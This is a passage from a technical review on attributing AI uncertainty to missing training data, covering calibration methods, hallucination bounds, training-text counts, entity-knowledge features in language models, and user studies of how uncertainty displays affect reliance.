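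*Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) avoids the autoencoder by changing one feature at a time. The method uses labelled calibration examples to convert the classifier's score into a probability. It does this twice, adding the new case to the examples once as healthy and once as having cancer, which gives a lower and an upper probability. The difference between them is the epistemic uncertainty, and a change that reduces it is called an "ensured explanation".

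Suppose a patient's interval runs from 0.70 to 0.95, and raising her marker by 15 points would give an interval from 0.88 to 0.94. The width would fall from 0.25 to 0.06, so the program would list this change. It can also combine changes to several features, and it ranks the results by weighing a narrow interval against a high probability. When an interval includes 0.5, either class could be the right prediction, so Löfström and colleagues put those changes in separate categories.

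This interval would be the same for patients A and C, because it depends only on the classifier's score, which is 0.98 for both. Changing C's age wouldn't alter the score, so the program would find no ensured explanation involving age. A wide interval shows that few calibration examples had similar scores, which is different from having few patients of a similar age.

### Explaining why the system rejected a case

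If the system withholds its prediction, the user may want to know which features led to the rejection. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, explain rejections with counterfactuals for classifiers that compare each input with a few typical examples. For patient C, a counterfactual might be that the system would have given a prediction if she had been 52. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) extends this to any system whose outputs are available. It fits a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the system's decisions near the rejected input, then uses that model to find either the important features or a counterfactual.

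*Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) uses semifactuals, which describe changes that would not have made a difference. In its loan example, the bank would still have rejected the application even if the applicant had earned $500 more a month and had no second credit card. The program looks for large changes to as few features as possible that leave the case rejected without making the system less certain. It then repeats the search with a penalty for reusing features, so the user gets several different explanations.

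For patient C, one result might be that the system would still reject her case even if her marker were 70. The clinic could then rule out the marker and investigate only age. With 30 features, three such explanations rule out only a few. Artelt and Hammer also warn that a semifactual can be misused to persuade people that nothing they do will change the decision.

They tested the method on four datasets with three types of classifier. In seven of the twelve combinations, at least 98 percent of the explanations were valid, but in the worst only 40 percent were. To create rejections with a known cause, they added noise to 30 percent of the features. The explanations included between 8 and 21 percent of these noisy features. Lower is better, because a semifactual should avoid the features that matter. But this is weak evidence, since each explanation changed only about one feature, so it would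 have missed most of the noisy ones anyway.

The rejection rule in that experiment would also have accepted patient C. The rule compares the classifier's probabilities with those for a set of calibration examples, and her probability of 0.98 is typical of correctly diagnosed women. Explaining rejections can reveal a gap in the data only if the gap causes rejections.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest set of feature values that would make a linear model reject a case regardless of its other features. If "age 25" were enough on its own, the clinic would know which feature to look at first.

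### What uncertain images have in common

*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) explains uncertainty with concepts, visual patterns that recur across many images, such as a type of fur or a blurred edge. Single pixels are of little use for describing a gap in a collection of photographs. The method takes a trained classifier and a set of new images, which need no labels, and works in four steps.

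1. It uses Monte Carlo dropout to measure the classifier's uncertainty about each image.
2. It fits two overlapping bell curves to these uncertainties, one for a certain group of images and one for an uncertain group. Every image then has a probability of belonging to the uncertain group.
3. It cuts the images of each group into patches and extracts the concepts that those patches share.
4. It scores how much each concept affects the probability from step 2.

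The third step uses non-negative matrix factorization. A pretrained network turns each patch into a list of numbers, none of them negative, and these lists form the rows of a matrix A. The program then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

A ≈ W Vᵀ.

Each column of V is a concept, and W contains the amount of each concept in each patch. One patch might contain 0.8 of a fur concept and 0.1 of a grass concept. Because concepts can be added but not subtracted, they tend to resemble recognisable parts of an image. The program does this separately for the two groups, so the uncertain images get their own concepts.

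In the fourth step, the program varies the amounts in W at random and calculates Sobol indices, which measure how much of the resulting variation in the probability involves each concept, alone or together with others. Averaging one image's scores with those of others in a group shows which concepts matter for uncertain images in general.

In one example, the classifier had learned ten breeds of dog and labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed. Its prediction came from the concepts of a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while its uncertainty came from those of a wolf's head, fur and legs. A developer who saw the wolf concepts in many uncertain images would know that the classifier was receiving pictures of wolves, and could add a class for them.

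The method also works on text. Roberts and colleagues trained a language model to predict people's occupations from short biographies, then examined the biographies it had classified as physicians'. Among those the model was uncertain about, the most important concept included female pronouns and had a correlation of 0.3 with gender. This may indicate gender bias, and it gives developers a specific group to check.

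The most relevant experiment tests whether concepts can separate useful new images from corrupted ones. Roberts and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of the ten dog breeds, added 150 images of things the classifier had never seen, and distorted 10 percent of the dog photographs. Unfamiliar and distorted images can both make a classifier uncertain, but only the unfamiliar ones are worth adding to the training data.

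The task was to keep the useful images in the uncertain group and filter out the distorted ones. The baselines removed the most uncertain images first. The concept method removed the images with the largest amounts of the noise concepts. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) for the percentage of useful images among those kept, averaged over 20 runs.

| Distortion | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Concept method |
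|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 79.6 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 77.2 | 76.7 | 88.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.3 | 70.8 | 88.8 |
| Motion blur | 77.5 | 80.4 | 89.2 |
| Radial blur | 82.2 | 73.1 | 86.2 |
| Wave distortion | 80.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Average | 79.9 | 78.5 | 88.4 |

If 40 percent of the images in the uncertain group were useless, removing images at random would score 60 rather than 50 on this scale, and removing them in a perfect order would score about 91. The average gain of almost ten points over epistemic uncertainty is therefore larger than it looks, but the gain for wave distortion was only half a point.

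In practice, a person would look at the concepts and pick out those that represent noise. Roberts and colleagues simulated this person with a logistic regression trained to recognise noise in image patches. This training gave their method information about what noise looks like, which the baselines lacked. A fairer comparison would have given the same information to a simple noise detector that didn't use concepts. Real people might also find some concepts hard to interpret, particularly if a single concept mixes blur with something useful.

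The grouping used total uncertainty, so a concept can also appear because two breeds look alike. Roberts and colleagues don't report retraining the classifier on the images their method selected, so it is unclear how much those images would have improved it.

### Whether the new data help

Sun and colleagues retrained their models, but only on data they already had. For the test cases that were in both the boundary type and the misclassification type, they trained a new model on the most similar training examples. Accuracy on these cases rose as they discarded more of the less similar examples, until too few examples were left. This shows that a specialised model can do better on difficult cases, but not what new records would add.

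Research on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label next, comes closer. The entropy difference has done better than total entropy at this task, but Houston and Cosma describe a less encouraging study by Sharma and Bilgic. It separated cases with strong evidence for more than one class from cases with little evidence for any. Labelling the first kind improved models more than labelling the second or using ordinary active learning. Cases with little evidence would most naturally trigger a report of missing training.

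A likely reason is that conflicting cases often lie in parts of the data with many similar cases, so one new label improves many other predictions, whereas a label for an isolated case may not affect any other prediction.

Houston and Cosma's results also suggest caution about outliers. They calculated how the odds of a mistake changed when each of their seven measures rose by one standard deviation. When similar patients had more mixed diagnoses, the odds were multiplied by between 1.8 and 3.0, depending on the classifier. Higher outlierness multiplied the odds by only 1.13 for logistic regression, made no significant difference for five other classifiers, and was associated with fewer mistakes for three. An unusual patient can be easy to classify if she is far from the classifier's decision boundary.

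These results show that outlier status alone is a poor reason to spend money on new records. But the tests covered only outliers already in the datasets, so they don't justify ignoring a group that is entirely absent, like young women in the clinic's data.

Some outliers are useless as training data. If the developer of the digit classifier asked someone to label the 5 percent of images that the ensemble was most uncertain about, almost all of them would be images of clothing, for which no digit is the right label. A marker of 900 is just as uninformative, because no patient has that value. Someone has to remove such cases before using uncertainty to decide what data to collect.

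The clinic should also consider how many future patients a new record would help. If 5 percent of its patients are in their twenties and new data would cut their error rate from 40 to 15 percent, the overall error rate falls by 1.25 percentage points. The same improvement for a group that makes up one patient in a thousand lowers the overall rate by 0.025 points. Data on the small group may still be worth the money if mistakes about its members are especially harmful, but the clinic can't determine that from the model's uncertainty alone.

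Even a precisely described gap can be difficult to fill. The clinic can recruit women by age, but it learns their marker levels only after the blood test. If 2 percent of women in their twenties have a marker above 80, 200 recruits of that age would include about four women like patient C. The clinic could find more by asking hospitals for young women who have already had a high result. But many of them would have been tested because they had symptoms, so cancer would be more common among them than among the young women the clinic normally sees.

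## Language models: linking uncertainty to the training text

The clinic can open its 1,000 records and see that none of the women is under 50, but nobody can check a language model's training data that way. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns from trillions of tokens, and most developers keep this training data secret.

Disagreement is also harder to measure when the output is text. If someone asks a model four times where Dante was born and gets "Florence", "In Florence", "Florence, Italy" and "the city of Florence", the entropy of the four wordings is 2 bits, although the answers all agree. Semantic entropy, which *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists among existing measures, groups answers by meaning first and gives 0. Answers can still vary when the model isn't missing any knowledge, since a request to name a French river has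 many correct answers. They can also agree on a mistake, as the members of an ensemble can.

Later training also makes it harder to link a model's uncertainty to its training text. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then post-train it to behave like a helpful assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse afterwards, so a confident answer may reflect post-training more than the training text.

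To justify telling a user that the model saw too little about a subject, a developer needs evidence about the training text and some reason to think the shortage affects the answer. Many errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and found one. More training text about the word probably would not have fixed DeepSeek-V3's error.

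### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. They also assume that the training text contains no false answers, though it may contain "I don't know", that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the text.

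Suppose the text contains ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people. The singleton rate is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the number of statements, or 2/10. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing, this rate estimates the probability that the next statement is about somebody new, so about 20 percent of further birthday statements would be about people missing from the text. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people at about the same rate. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the model's error rate should be about 20 percent.

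The errors don't have to be about the two people who appear once. Those two only help to estimate how many people are missing.

The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how much of the training text and how much of the model's own output the model rates as more likely than a certain threshold.

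With s = 0.2, δ = 0 and 100 million statements, the error rate is at least 18.0 percent. With a million statements, this lower bound drops to 7.7 percent, and with ten thousand it is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate. For 100 million statements, that means an error rate of at most 20.1 percent.

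A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. The theorem therefore explains why pretraining produces false statements, but not why they survive post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presented an earlier version of the argument. It found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about systematic matters such as arithmetic, or about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, so it does not explain invented references to well-known articles.

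A developer also cannot calculate a model's error rate by counting singletons. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried treating the earlier bound as an equation and found that its coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The miscalibration term also depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unobserved. And the theorem gives an average over many people, while a user who asks about one person needs to know what the text contains about that person.

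### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made such counts for trivia questions. For the question about Dante's birthplace, their program counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Of the 300 selected documents they checked, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent had some relevant information.

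BLOOM-176B, a large model of the time, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when its training text contained about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent when it contained about 10,000. People with access to background text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions weren't simply harder. To test for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues removed all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents. The retrained model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall.

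A subject can be common in the training text while the fact in question is rare, so it mattered that the study counted documents that mention both names. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, no longer predicted accuracy.

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported similar results for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by model size, in billions of parameters.

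| Subject of the question | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the most frequent in the text | 86.5 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Appears exactly once | 53.6 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| News from after the cut-off date | 33.9 | 38.2 | 43.6 |

The gap in the last row is exaggerated. To remove news questions that the models could answer from older knowledge, Ye and colleagues discarded every question that any of the three models got right in 11 open-ended attempts. This also removed the easier questions. There was still a gap without the filter, but its size varied.

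The middle row is a reason not to treat rarity as ignorance. The largest model was right about two-thirds of the time on subjects that appear once, so a message that it "lacks training" on them would usually accompany a correct answer, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses from the options. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), discusses how overall accuracy can hide the difference between common and rare subjects. For example, the largest model would score 90 percent on a test with nine questions about frequent subjects for every question about a subject that appears once.

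Training exposure mattered much less for arithmetic word problems. The largest model solved 90 percent of a set it had trained on and 88 percent of a matching set it had not trained on. A low count of similar problems in the training text would be a poor reason to warn users about a calculation.

Counts can also be wrong. A search for "New York City" will miss "NYC". *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) therefore adds up the counts for all of a country's names, such as "U.S.A." and "United States". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts both the entity and the particular name used in the question, because a person may appear in the training text often under one name and rarely under another. It leaves out entities with a count of zero, since the program that links names to entities may have missed them.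 Kandpal and colleagues did the same. Neither study's results therefore cover entities that never appear in the training text, the case where telling users that the model lacks training data would seem most clearly justified.

Errors can also come from too much text about something else. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a common association can outweigh the evidence in a prompt. Suppose the training text mentions Michael Jordan the basketball player 100 times as often as Michael I. Jordan the computer scientist. If the wording of a question favours the scientist by 20 to 1, the overall odds still favour the player by 5 to 1. The text might contain thousands of documents about the scientist, in which case it would be wrong to blame the error on a lack of training. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) therefore studies the relative strength of competing associations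 rather than rarity alone.

### Using counts as the uncertainty signal

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from the training text to decide when a model should look something up. The system searches OLMo 2's 4 trillion training tokens in milliseconds.

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often each name in the question occurs. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves documents from Wikipedia.
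2. After each sentence, a small model extracts claims of the form (subject, relation, object). If the subject and object of any claim never occur within the same 1,000-token passage, the system retrieves documents about the subject and relation, and the model writes the sentence again.

One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's name is rare, so the first check triggers a search, and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski but then gives his mother as Anna Żuławski. His name and hers never occur together in the training text, so the system searches again and finds the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. DRAGIN, which relies on signals from inside the model, assigned low uncertainty to the wrong director.

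The table groups 1,000 such questions by the average count of their names and shows the percentage in each group that the smallest OLMo 2 model answered correctly. Each group combines narrower published groups.

| Average count | Questions | No search | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 416 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 51–1,000 | 335 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 34.6 |
| Over 1,000 | 249 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 42.1 |

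For the rarest names, the model's own uncertainty was almost useless for deciding when to search, while using counts doubled the model's accuracy. Other evidence suggests that the counts select the right questions. With only the first check, the system searched for about three-quarters of the questions and got 27.6 percent right, compared with 23.7 percent for a system that searched once for every question.

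But a threshold that works for deciding when to search may not suit telling users that the model lacks training. A threshold of 1,000 would put a warning on 751 of the 1,000 questions. Without a search, the model did no worse on questions with counts from 51 to 1,000 than on those above 1,000, so a cut-off near 50 would make more sense here. The average count is also unsuitable for a message, because if a question names an obscure film and the United States, the country's high count hides the film's low one.

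The second check caught only 52 percent of the false sentences from wrong answers in one dataset and 47 percent in another. In most of the cases it missed, the two names occurred together but in a different relation. For example, the model might call a director's wife his mother. Also searching for the whole claim as a phrase raised detection to 81 and 77 percent but required 39 to 51 percent more searches. The analysis looked only at wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the check rejects true sentences. Min and colleagues accept some false alarms because an unnecessary search does little harm, but an unnecessary message to a user would be a false statement about the model's training.

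They also applied OLMo 2's counts to models whose training text is secret. On the same kind of question, GPT-5-chat, a 2025 model, scored 50.1 percent without searching and 59.7 percent when the counts determined when it searched. The best competing method reached 51.0 percent. This can work partly because large text collections resemble each other. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the document counts from five collections. This supports using one collection to decide when another model should search. But counts from one collection can't establish that GPT-5-chat's developer had no text about a particular film, and a count from old text will be zero for anything that happened later.

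### Features that mark a name as known

Some models also have an internal signal of whether they can recall facts about a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal by splitting a model's internal state into features with sparse autoencoders, the method Benson and colleagues used on satellite embeddings.

They asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active for known and unknown names. The best features separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active for "LeBron James", and another for the invented player "Wilson Brown".

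To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues increased their strength. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. When they removed the unknown-name feature's influence from the model's weights, refusals fell a lot. They had found the features in the pretrained model, so post-training apparently reused an existing signal.

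In the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features associated with being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and gave no answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for a question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes produced hesitant words instead of "basketball".

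The explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a similar experiment on an open model. Doubling features specific to Jordan made basketball the top answer for Batkin, but its probability rose only from 3.4 to 12.5 percent.

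A familiar name can also trigger an answer the model has no basis for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several "known" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the model eventually declined to answer. Document counts have the same weakness if they count only documents that mention the name in the question.

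Ferrando and colleagues used the model's answers to decide which names counted as known, without looking at the training text. An active unknown-name feature is therefore evidence that the model can't recall the facts, whatever the reason. The training text might have covered those facts often, but under a different spelling of the name. Ye and colleagues argue that OLMo 2's internal states contain information about rare facts that its answers don't express. For the smallest model and subjects that appear once in the training text, a simple classifier could use those states to separate correct from incorrect with a score of 84 percent, while the model's own answers were 54 percent correct. The two scores measure different things, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure hidden knowledge.

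### When a model says it doesn't know

A statement such as "I don't have information about this person" is itself generated text. The experiment with the famous basketball player shows that a model can produce it while the relevant facts are still in its weights. Conversely, when Ferrando and colleagues asked models whether they were sure they knew an unknown name, the models leaned towards "yes". The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has separate representations of whether a question is answerable and whether it will decline to answer.

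Ye and colleagues had OLMo 2 judge whether its own answers were correct. They conclude that the largest model does this reliably for content in its training text, but no better than chance for later news. The model may be less reliable than they conclude, because the first column of figures in their table matches the score it would have got by calling every answer correct.

| Questions | Answers correct (%) | Self-judgements correct (%) |
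|---|---|---|
| Frequent subjects | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Subjects that appear once | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Later news | 43.6 | 54.8 |

For subjects in the training text, the judgements were about as accurate as giving every answer the same verdict. For later news, calling every answer wrong would have scored 56.4 percent, slightly more than the model did. The judgements may still contain some information, but their accuracy doesn't show that they do. Ye and colleagues say they did not account for the balance of correct and incorrect answers. Asking the model to reason step by step first didn't help with the news questions.

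Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for much of this behaviour. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other may give partial credit. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and giving 0 points for "I don't know".

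Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the average score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. At 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. The model does best to answer in the first case and decline in the second, even though its training text is the same in both. A user therefore can't tell from "I don't know" whether the text lacked the fact or the developer chose a strict threshold.

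The developer is best placed to link a model's uncertainty to its training text, because it has both the text and the model's internal states, and outsiders usually have neither. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods for studying a model's internals need its weights and activations, which aren't available for proprietary models. The direct evidence here about training text comes from open models smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

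For an open model, a message could give the evidence: "The training text mentions this film 12 times, and never in the same passage as the person named in this answer." For a closed model, an outsider using counts from OLMo 2's training text could say only that a large public collection of text rarely mentions the film.

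## How people understand and use these reports

A message about missing training data is of little use if readers misunderstand it or don't know how to respond. Developers can present the same gap in several ways, and user studies suggest that people easily misread some common ones.

### One gap in different formats

Patient C is 25, but the clinic's records start at age 50. The table gives examples of what her doctor might see beside the prediction of cancer.

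| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | "Epistemic uncertainty: 0.53 bits" |
| Interval | "Probability of cancer: 10 to 90 percent" |
| Shaded map | A chart of age against marker level, with shading where the clinic has no records and a dot for the patient |
| Nearest examples | Three women aged 50, 51 and 50, with markers of 90, 88 and 91, all with cancer |
| Count | "150 of the 1,000 women had a marker within ten points of hers. None was under 50." |
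| Sentence | "The model learned only from women aged 50 to 75, so its cut-off may be wrong at 25." |

A program can sort patients by the number, but few doctors would know whether 0.53 bits is a lot. The interval is easier to connect with the diagnosis, but it shows only how far apart the models' predictions are. If all the models gave patient B an even chance of cancer, her interval would run from 50 to 50 percent, and her doctor could mistake that for certainty.

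Like an ecologist's map of where a model applies, the map clearly shows that C is far from the data, but it can't show 200 features at once. People seem to find such charts natural. *EUCA* (2021), a study of what non-experts want from explanations, showed participants how outcomes were distributed in the training data. One felt more confident where the curve was higher, because the system had "a big pool of data to pull from". Some wanted to find their own case on the chart and look up similar ones.

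Similar cases can also mislead. All three of patient C's nearest neighbours had cancer, so a hurried doctor could take them as confirmation and overlook their ages. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations of a biased model that included correct but unhelpful information. The longest version added profiles of similar people from the training data and charts of the candidate's scores. Because the profiles and charts appeared together, the study can't isolate the profiles' effect, but its overall result is a good reason to leave out examples that don't make the gap clearer.

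The count depends on what the clinic means by "similar". If the clinic compared only marker levels, it would mislead the doctor by reporting 150 women like patient C, so the definition has to appear with the count. The sentence needs the least interpretation from the doctor, but someone must first work out that age is the problem.

### Three messages and the evidence for them

The clinic can make the sentence more specific as it learns more about the gap.

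| Message | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This prediction may be unreliable because the model lacks relevant data or training." | An uncertainty measure that rose when the clinic left a group of women out of the training data, and that also tends to be high when the model is wrong |
| "The training records include no women under 50. They do not show whether a marker of 90 means cancer at 25." | A search of the records by age, and a doctor's judgement that age could matter |
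| "Another hospital tested this model on 200 women in their twenties, and 40 percent of the predictions were wrong. Adding records of other young women cut this to 15 percent. Refer this patient to a specialist." | Known diagnoses for the 200 women, and a control model trained with the same number of extra records from older women |

The first message needs the word "may" because high uncertainty can have other causes. The third message would make sense while the clinic waits for permission to use the other hospital's records. It helps the doctor most, but it could be wrong in more ways, for instance if the 200 women were not typical of the clinic's young patients.

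Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, suggest labeling explanations with what they can't show. For example, a description of training data helps people assess the data's coverage but does not verify individual predictions. The label for patient C could be "This does not mean that the prediction is wrong." Anik and Bunt also want every explanation to offer at least one suitable next step, as the third message does.

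### Four outcomes that studies measure

A study can measure whether people understand a message, trust the system, follow its predictions, or make the right final decisions. These outcomes can move in different directions. For example, a doctor may report less trust in the system and still follow every prediction.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance and under-reliance using only the cases where a person's first decision differs from the system's prediction. Among these cases, over-reliance is the share of the system's wrong predictions that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its correct predictions that the person does not switch to.

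Suppose a doctor initially disagrees with the clinic's model about 20 patients, and the model is wrong about 8 of them and right about 12. She switches to 6 of the wrong predictions and 9 of the right ones, so her over-reliance is 75 percent and her under-reliance is 25 percent. The clinic then puts the same warning on every prediction, and she switches to only 4 of the wrong ones and 6 of the right ones. Her over-reliance falls to 50 percent, but her under-reliance doubles to 50 percent, and she now gets 10 of the 20 diagnoses right instead of 11.

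### Displays of uncertainty in general

In most user studies, participants see how uncertain a prediction is but are not told that the model lacked data. These studies are still useful, because a report that a model lacked data will have the same problems if it uses a number or an interval.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line, and another added a shaded band for the uncertainty. A third also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out. Participants picked out days on the chart, and the table gives their average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

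| Task | Line only | With band | With band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Highest absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Lowest uncertainty about care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Highest uncertainty about absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants could read the forecasts but not their uncertainty. Many looked for the day when the band was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest. A band from 9 to 11 absences is higher than one from 2 to 8, but its forecast is much more certain.

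An information button opened a short note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. People made the same mistakes even after reading it. The study doesn't show whether the note helped a little, because both versions with a band included it.

The band also lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, although they did about as well as before on the other questions. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Nine wanted explanations of the forecasts, such as why the system had picked out a particular day. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the band with text warnings above a threshold, worked examples and recommended actions, but they did not test these alternatives.

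The August 2026 study of blood-cell images, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, asked five medical experts about nine predictions. Three were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts saw the image, the prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Nobody judged the images without a score, so the results don't show whether the scores prevented some mistakes.

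The experts then saw which parts of the cell contributed most to the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise in correct predictions and fall in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong answer, each time because the explanation matched the expert's own reasons for doubt. Agreeing with a model about what makes an image difficult can apparently make people trust its answer more. The study recorded changes in confidence but no second diagnosis, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mistakes the explanations would have corrected.

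Larger studies have found some benefits. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) compared people who had no AI help with people who saw a prediction, either alone or with its uncertainty. Its first experiment had 445 participants. According to *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), the uncertainty information significantly improved performance across three experiments.

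Format and wording can also make a difference. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) asked non-experts to judge 15 images of skin lesions. According to Rollwagen and colleagues, it found that people's reliance was better adjusted when they saw uncertainty as a frequency, such as "3 in 10". In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is a little discouraging for reports of missing training, which are usually worded impersonally, although neither phrase gave a reason for the doubt.

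Explaining why an AI system is uncertain may have little effect on users' confidence or reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation, with about 200 participants in total. Average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and neither confidence nor self-reported reliance differed significantly. Participants were, however, more confident when the system's certainty was high.

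### Lack of knowledge compared with noise

Holstein and colleagues come closer to testing a report of missing training, because they told people which kind of uncertainty affected a prediction. Participants estimated the price of a home, saw a simulated AI estimate in the form of a price range, and could then change their answer. The researchers measured reliance as

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (midpoint of the range − first estimate).

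Someone who first guesses $300,000, sees a range with a midpoint of $400,000 and moves to $350,000 has a reliance of 0.5.

In the first experiment, 40 people were told that the range reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (a plain name for epistemic uncertainty), and 40 were told that it reflected "data uncertainty" (noise). Both groups relied less on wider ranges. Reliance fell about 50 percent more steeply in the knowledge uncertainty group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08).

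The second experiment had 80 new participants. One group saw only the range, and the other also saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance was almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.45. The table covers cases in the group with separate ratings where a person's first guess lay outside the range. It shows how much reliance changed compared with a rating of "very low".

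| Rating | Knowledge uncertainty | Data uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| High | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Very high | −0.24 | −0.27 |

None of the differences between the two kinds was statistically significant. The separate ratings may still have had some effect. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw them rejected the advice more often when uncertainty was high (adjusted p = 0.026 for data uncertainty and 0.053 for knowledge uncertainty).

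*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) found the opposite difference in an experiment that asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty lowered reliance compared with showing none, but noise lowered it more than lack of knowledge did. Together, these experiments give little reason to expect that attributing uncertainty to missing knowledge will make people especially cautious.

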